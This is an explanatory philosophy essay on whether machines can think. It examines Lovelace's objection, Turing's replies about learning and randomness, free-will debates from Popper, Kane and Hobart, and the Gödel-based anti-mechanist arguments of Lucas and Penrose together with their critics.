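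How unpredictable something is depends on how much the observer knows and can calculate. Turing's program becomes predictable once the observer has a copy, and the language model at temperature zero becomes predictable if he can see every request on the server. When a waiter learns what a regular customer will order on each day of the week, she is still as much a thinker as she was on her first visit, when he could not predict her order, and her mind would not improve if he forgot what he had learned.

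People and machines can both be predictable to one observer and unpredictable to another. At present, a machine's exact state is often easier to know, because engineers can copy its memory and nobody can copy a brain. This is a practical difference, and a scanner that could record a person's exact brain state would presumably not stop that person from thinking.

Surprise alone is very weak evidence of a mind, because dice, avalanches and scrambling programs surprise us constantly. It would count for more if things with minds surprised us more often than things without them. A chess master differs from dice because a weak player who cannot predict the master's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that it will be good and that he will lose. The quality of the moves suggests ability, and a weak player can make the same prediction when he faces a chess program.

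## Whether following fixed rules excludes thinking

A chess program can beat the person who wrote it, but its instructions and its opponent's moves determine every move it makes. Many people conclude that it cannot be thinking, however well it plays. Some argue that a machine merely carries out orders. Others argue that thinking requires a freedom that nothing determined can have, or that a theorem of mathematical logic shows machines have a limit that people do not.

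### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers usually add "only" to the second remark.

In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing accepted Ada Lovelace's suggestion that a machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he denied that we must know what our orders will lead to. He compared this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands how it germinates.

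In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program that learned to play better than he did. Samuel agreed with Lovelace, and insisted in 1960 that a machine puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He was right in the sense that every move followed from the program and the games it had played. But Samuel had not thought of those moves, and in many positions he would have chosen worse ones. A theorem also follows from its axioms, and we still credit the mathematician who finds it.

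Turing thought that Lovelace's account accurately described how people used computers in his day. A mathematician planned the whole calculation beforehand and wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen. The mistake was to assume that people could use computers only in this way.

Another form of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He expected his critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act on Turing's part and was no credit to the machine, but he pointed out that finding something surprising takes the same creative act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine.

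A critic might argue that when a novel surprises us, we credit the novelist and not the paper, so we should credit the programmer and not the machine. The comparison fails for Arthur Samuel's checkers program, because a novelist knows how her story ends and Samuel did not know how his program would play. That doesn't mean the program deserves the credit. Nobody designed the pattern of a particular snowflake, yet we don't call the snowflake original. Producing something unforeseen is therefore not enough for originality, though following someone's orders does not rule it out.

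### Machines that change their own instructions

Turing's fuller answer was that a machine could learn. In his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he imagined a machine whose instructions could modify themselves when there was good reason. After a while, the instructions might have changed beyond recognition but still produce the results the machine's makers wanted, and more efficiently. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who had learned much from his master "but had added much more by his own work".

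It seems paradoxical that a machine's rules could change, since they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, whatever happens to it. Turing answered that the rules that change are less fundamental ones, and he drew a comparison with the United States Constitution, under which Congress passes and repeals laws while the procedure for passing them stays the same. Similarly, the thermostat that learned how fast a room warms up used a fixed rule to adjust its stored number.

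In another talk from about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing observed that a teacher could arrange a machine's lessons so that they automatically gave it a structure the teacher had already planned. He called this a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine, as was done with the Mechanical Turk. He therefore proposed that the machine be taught by a good schoolmaster who was not allowed to know how it worked inside. The mechanic who had built it could repair it but could not take part in the lessons.

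Developers of large language models resemble both the schoolmaster and the mechanic in some ways. They write the training procedure and heavily influence the result, but they do not choose the numbers that training produces. Parents and schools also heavily influence children, and Turing asked whether anyone could be certain that their own original work had not just grown from a seed that teaching had planted.

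He also asked whether a machine could ever do more with an idea than respond once and fall silent, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it. He compared minds to an atomic pile, in which each neutron may release others. If each idea prompts 0.8 further ideas on average, a single new idea leads to a total of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

ideas, counting itself, and then the process dies out. If each prompts 1.1, the total grows without limit. Turing thought that most human minds were of the first kind and a small proportion of the second, and he saw no reason why a machine could not be of the second kind. He admitted that this comparison was not a convincing argument, and it isn't one, since a program that prints endless variations on a sentence also never falls silent.

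Lovelace's objection holds for a payroll program, because someone else planned every step the program takes. The objection does not apply to everything that follows instructions.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Critics have also made what Turing called the argument from informality of behaviour. It holds that a man who regulated his life by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, but that there are no such rules, so men are not machines. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but the rule doesn't cover a fault that turns both on together. She may decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write a set of rules to cover every such case.

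It is a fallacy to argue that people can't be machines because they don't live by a rule book. Even if everyone who lives by a rule book is a machine, there may be machines that don't live by one. Turing thought the argument appealed to people because they confused two kinds of rule. A rule of conduct is an instruction that someone can be aware of and act on, such as "stop at red lights". A law of behaviour, such as Turing's example that a man will squeak if you pinch him, describes what a person's body does whether or not the person knows the law.

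If we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, the argument becomes valid, because a machine must have laws that describe what it does. But then we have no reason to accept the other premise, that people have no complete set of such laws. We know that drivers have no complete rule book because we can easily think of cases it would miss, but we don't know whether complete laws govern a driver's body. Failing to find those laws by watching her would prove little, as Turing showed with his unguessable program on the Manchester computer.

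The same distinction applies to machines. A language model's processor follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but no programmer gave the model a rule for what to say to a grieving widow. The processor can follow its rules without the model looking up answers in a list of rules, just as a driver's nerve cells can obey the laws of chemistry without the driver consulting a chemistry book.

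Turing's remarks on logic suggest that following rules can leave room for judgement. He noted that the rules of logic usually allow a reasoner to take many different steps. If you know that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, you may infer that Socrates is mortal. You may also infer that Socrates is a man or it is raining, which is equally valid but useless. Turing wrote that the choice among permitted steps makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not between a sound and a fallacious one.

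A machine makes its choices by following rules, so a critic can say that it never really chooses. But the rules need not guarantee a good choice. A chess program may score each possible move by counting pieces and estimating how safe the king is, then play the highest-scoring move. Its arithmetic can be perfect while its estimate of the king's safety is badly wrong. The program therefore has something that functions like judgement and can fail as judgement does. The exactness of its arithmetic does not settle whether this is judgement.

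### Freedom and chance

Some philosophers object to determinism itself. In the lecture "Of Clouds and Clocks" (1965), Karl Popper imagined things arranged in a line from the most disorderly, such as clouds, to the most regular, such as clocks. After Newton, many people came to believe that clouds are clocks too, and that they look disorderly only because we know too little about them. Popper thought this a nightmare. If it were true, he said, a deaf physicist who had never heard music could write Mozart's symphonies by studying only the physical state of Mozart's body.

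Popper also thought that determinism undermines reasoning. He argued that if physical causes fix all our beliefs, then a determinist believes in determinism because of the state of his brain, and is deceiving himself when he thinks that arguments persuaded him. This is the best reason to think that thought needs freedom, because if Popper is right, determinism means that nobody ever believes anything for a good reason. A lack of freedom alone would be less worrying, since most of our thoughts are not free in any obvious way. Someone who knows her tables cannot help thinking of 56 when she hears "seven times eight", but she is still thinking.

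But a belief can have both a physical cause and a good reason. The gears of the shopkeeper's working adding machine make it show 12 when he enters 7 and 5, and 13 when he enters 7 and 6, so what it shows depends on what the right answer is. A brain could likewise be a physical system whose beliefs change when the evidence does. Popper could correctly reply that a designer gave the adding machine its sensitivity to arithmetic, but natural selection and learning can also produce such sensitivity, and neither requires anything undetermined.

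Popper thought freedom required something between chance and rigid control, in which aims and promises guide movements without fixing every detail. He took an example from the physicist Arthur Compton, who had promised to give a lecture at Yale on a certain afternoon and turned up. Chance would not have brought him there. Popper illustrated this kind of control with a soap bubble, whose skin holds a disorderly cloud of air together while the air supports the skin.

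#### When a choice is the agent's own

In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane gave a more exact account of how an undetermined choice could belong to the person who makes it. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane supposed that she makes two efforts at once, one to resist each desire, and that noise in her brain leaves it open which will succeed. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane held that some free actions, though not all, must be like this, because such choices form the character from which our other actions follow.

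R. E. Hobart had argued the opposite view in "Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It" (1934). He wrote that, to the extent that a man's actions are undetermined, it is as if his legs suddenly carried him somewhere he did not want to go. On his view, a person's wishes, character and reasons have to produce an action for it to be something the person does rather than something that merely happens in them.

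Kane's account answers part of this, since the businesswoman wants both outcomes and neither resembles a twitch of the legs. But suppose two women have exactly the same past and character and are making the same two efforts, and one stops to help while the other walks on. Nothing about them explains the difference. Kane replied that a man who swings at a glass table is responsible for breaking it even if chance could have made the blow fail. That seems right, but the businesswoman's case is harder. The man was trying to do only one thing, while she has two aims and chance determines which one she achieves.

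Hobart was a compatibilist, meaning he thought freedom could exist in a deterministic world. On this view, a customer who orders soup because she is cold and likes soup orders freely, even if physics fixed her order long ago. She would not be free if someone had threatened her, or if she would have said "soup" no matter what she wanted. Opponents reply that she controls neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, so she does not control what follows from them. Philosophers still disagree about this, but we can test the argument about machines without settling it.

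If compatibilists are right, being determined doesn't stop a machine from being free. If everything is determined and therefore nobody is free, then people think without freedom, so thinking does not require it. If people are free because some of their choices are undetermined, an engineer can make a machine's choices undetermined too, by connecting it to radioactive material. Kane would reasonably object that the machine would also need aims that matter to it and conflict with each other, but then it would be missing only the aims, since its choices would already be undetermined.

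#### A calculator with a coin

Suppose a calculator tosses a coin before each sum and adds 1 to the total if the coin lands heads. It now answers 7 + 5 with either 12 or 13. It is less determined and less accurate than before, and it is no nearer to thinking. If the coin instead decided only whether to add the numbers from left to right or from right to left, the calculator would still be undetermined and all its answers would be correct, but nobody would believe that it had begun to think.

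Turing took much the same view in his 1951 talk. He argued that if a brain is a sort of machine, and somebody could in principle calculate what it will do, then a large enough computer with the right program could imitate it. He noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics made such a calculation impossible. Another difficulty was that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a program's behaviour is completely determined. Turing suggested that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may really have free will but nobody can tell this from our behaviour. In that second case, even a perfect imitation of a man would be "a mere sham".

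Turing did not know how anyone could decide between these alternatives. Either way, he thought, a machine that imitates a brain has to appear to have free will. He suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but added that this was not really necessary, since pseudo-randomness would look the same. He did not think either kind of randomness solved the main problem of how to program a machine to think. In his 1950 paper he had mentioned that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, but said he would not use the phrase himself.

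Turing may have believed that chance plays a part in how brains work. In his introduction to the talk, Jack Copeland cites an interview in which the mathematician Max Newman recalled Turing's deep conviction that the real brain has a roulette wheel in it somewhere. Copeland adds that nobody knows whether Turing would have inferred from this that we have free will.

Turing did see a use for randomness in searching. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and go up, or pick numbers at random until one works. Random picking avoids wasting time on a long stretch that contains no solutions, and he thought it better for learning, where there are probably very many satisfactory solutions. In his own example, however, going in order is faster. The only solution is 81, since (8 + 1)² = 81, and someone who starts at 51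 finds it on the 31st try, whereas random picking takes about 150 tries on average.

Turing also wanted to give each learning machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to settle its choices, which gives a good test of whether chance matters to thought. He said an experimenter could fake the digits at ten places on the tape to steer the machine's development. About one machine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would get the same ten digits by luck. If the faked machine and the lucky one are otherwise identical, they go through exactly the same steps and give the same answers. It would be strange if only the lucky one thought.

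Kane may be right that some kinds of responsibility require undetermined choices. That would be a reason not to blame a deterministic machine, or perhaps anyone in a deterministic world, but it would not show that the machine cannot reason.

### A question that a machine cannot answer correctly

The third argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, and the rules are exact enough for a machine to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel's theorem, as Barkley Rosser later strengthened it, is that in any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic, some statement of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved.

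Gödel numbered the system's formulas and proofs, so that claims about what it can prove became claims about numbers. He was then able to construct a statement, usually called *G*, that amounts to the claim

*G*: this system contains no proof of *G*.

Suppose the system proved *G*. It could then check that proof and so prove that a proof of *G* exists, which is the denial of *G*. The system would then be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it contains no proof of *G*, which is what *G* states, and *G* is therefore true.

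Turing had obtained a similar result about machines in 1936, and it is easier to apply here. Suppose a machine called Checker can answer the question "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to anything?" about any machine we describe to it. We can then build another machine, Contrary, with a copy of Checker inside it. Whatever anyone asks Contrary, it works out how Checker would answer the question about Contrary, then does the opposite. The table shows what happens when we ask Checker whether Contrary will ever answer "Yes".

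| Checker's answer about Contrary | What Contrary does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answers "No" to everything | Checker is wrong |
| No | Answers "Yes" | Checker is wrong |
| None, because it calculates for ever | Never answers | Checker has failed to give the right answer, "No" |

Contrary works like the lamp that stays dark whenever someone predicts that it will light. Improving Checker does not help, because we can build a new Contrary around the improved version. Any machine that gives a definite answer to every question of this kind must therefore get some wrong.

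#### Turing on infallibility

In his 1947 lecture, Turing considered the objection that a mathematician faced with a question a machine cannot answer would look for new methods until he found the answer. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could be built to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, but we tend to overlook their blunders and give them another chance, whereas "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems about what machines cannot decide do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

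The first half of this conclusion goes slightly beyond what the mathematics proves. If being infallible means answering every question correctly, then no machine is infallible, intelligent or not. If it means never giving a wrong answer, the theorems imply only that the machine must leave some questions unanswered. A mathematician who answered only when she had a proof would also leave some unanswered, and she might still be very intelligent.

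Turing gave a further reason in his *Heretical Theory* talk. He believed that a mathematician who can hit on an entirely new method is unavoidably liable to make mistakes, and he observed that the most reliable people seldom find really new methods. The theorems do not prove this claim about how discovery works, but it fits the bead and birthday examples, where a solver who refuses to risk an error also has to give up some correct answers.

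#### Lucas and Putnam

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas wrote that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove that "minds cannot be explained as machines". He held that any machine is a physical version of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot prove but that we, from outside the system, can see to be true. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

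Adding *G* to the machine as a new axiom does not avoid this problem, since the enlarged system has a new statement of the same kind. Turing had already replied that the person beats only one machine at a time, and that there may always be a cleverer one. Lucas answered that if a person can beat any machine that anyone specifies, he is not the same as any of them. This is a fair answer if he really can beat any machine, since he doesn't need to beat them all at once.

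It is doubtful that he can. In an essay of 1960, Hilary Putnam had already objected to arguments of this kind. What Gödel's reasoning establishes is that

if the system is consistent, then *G* is true.

A machine that runs the system can prove that too. To reach *G* itself, the person has to know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a short list of simple axioms but impossible for a machine complicated enough to match a human mind. Likewise, in the table, we can say that Contrary never answers "Yes", and so beat Checker, only if we know that Checker never gives a wrong answer.

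People have wrongly believed that even a short list of principles was consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years trying to derive arithmetic from a few principles that he took to be truths of logic. In 1902, while the second volume of his work on this was being printed, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that one of the principles led to a contradiction.

There are also statements that a particular person cannot consistently assert, such as C. H. Whiteley's 1962 example, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can say so, just as we can see the truth of a formula that a machine cannot prove, but this does not show that they are cleverer than Lucas.

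Lucas answered the objection that people are themselves inconsistent. The ordinary rules of logic allow us to derive any statement from a contradiction. Suppose a system proves both that the kettle is on and that it isn't. The first statement implies that the kettle is on or 0 = 1. The second rules out the kettle being on, so 0 = 1. An inconsistent machine would therefore assert everything, but people assert some statements and reject others. So in the abstract of *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas compares our inconsistencies to the occasional malfunctioning of a machine that is otherwise sound.

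This explains slips well enough. A mathematician who writes a plus sign for a minus when she is tired will usually correct it when somebody points it out. But after long thought Frege accepted the principle that led to contradiction, and he applied it as he meant to, so his settled way of reasoning was inconsistent. He still didn't assert that 0 = 1, because nobody draws every conclusion that their principles allow. This selectiveness doesn't show that people are consistent, since a machine with inconsistent principles can also avoid asserting everything if it draws only some inferences, as Cherniak thought any finite thinker must.

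In *Satan stultified* (2003), Lucas accepted Paul Benacerraf's point that the argument cannot be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises too. The most important premise is that we are consistent and can know it. Without it, each of us could still be a machine whose Gödel formula we can't recognise as true. Gödel himself thought that his theorems did not refute mechanism on their own, and Krajewski (2020) agrees in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*. Krajewski also claims to show by general theorems that Lucas's way of outdoing machines would make Lucas's own arithmetic inconsistent.

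#### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose tried to do without a separate proof of consistency in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In his argument, a mathematician learns that a program, *F*, captures every method she regards as beyond doubt. She therefore believes that *F* never proves a falsehood, and concludes from this that *F*'s Gödel statement is true. But *F* cannot prove that statement, so *F* does not capture all her methods.

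On its own this shows at most that she cannot know which program she is. She might be running one that she could never recognise, or could never see to be sound. Penrose thought this implausible and added a second argument, which only supposes that she is *F*. She can then consider a larger system, consisting of everything that follows from *F* and that supposition. She trusts her own reasoning, so she trusts this system and accepts its Gödel statement too. But she reached that statement by reasoning from the supposition that she is *F*, so the larger system should be able to prove it, but it can't. Penrose concluded that the supposition was false, and that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

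David Chalmers gave the main rebuttal in 1995. Penrose's argument requires the mathematician to be certain that her own reasoning is sound. Chalmers argued that a reasoner capable of arithmetic who has this certainty can derive a contradiction even without supposing that she is a machine. The contradiction therefore comes from the certainty, and she should give that up rather than the supposition that she is a program. Similarly, Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It would not be surprising if a careful mathematician were in the same position, and the history of mathematics gives her good reason to be less certain of her reasoning.

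The argument may also rule out too much. Copeland notes that, if it worked, it would exclude a very broad range of machines, including imaginary ones that can look up answers no ordinary computer could calculate. Penrose has acknowledged that it applies widely, but Copeland doubts that Penrose has made clear what scientific account of the mind would remain.

Penrose allowed that mathematicians make mistakes, but said they can correct them and that his argument concerned what they can establish in principle. Lucas's reply about malfunctions is similar. Both men need to treat human errors as faults in carrying out a sound method. Their opponents say that a fallible method may be the only one people have. Turing wanted machines to be allowed errors too, since their wrong answers could come from trying new methods rather than from broken parts. The dispute depends on which errors are faults and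 which are part of a settled way of reasoning. If Kripke is right that even a machine's breakdowns count as breakdowns only in relation to what its designer intended, logic alone will not decide which human errors are faults.

The part of the argument that survives is that no machine can answer every question about machines correctly, and no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. But nobody has shown that people can do either. Defenders of Lucas can still point out that Frege gave up his principle when Russell showed him that it led to a contradiction, which a fixed formal system could not do. But a programmer could write a machine that checked its axioms for contradictions and withdrew an axiom whenever it found one, all by following a fixed rule.
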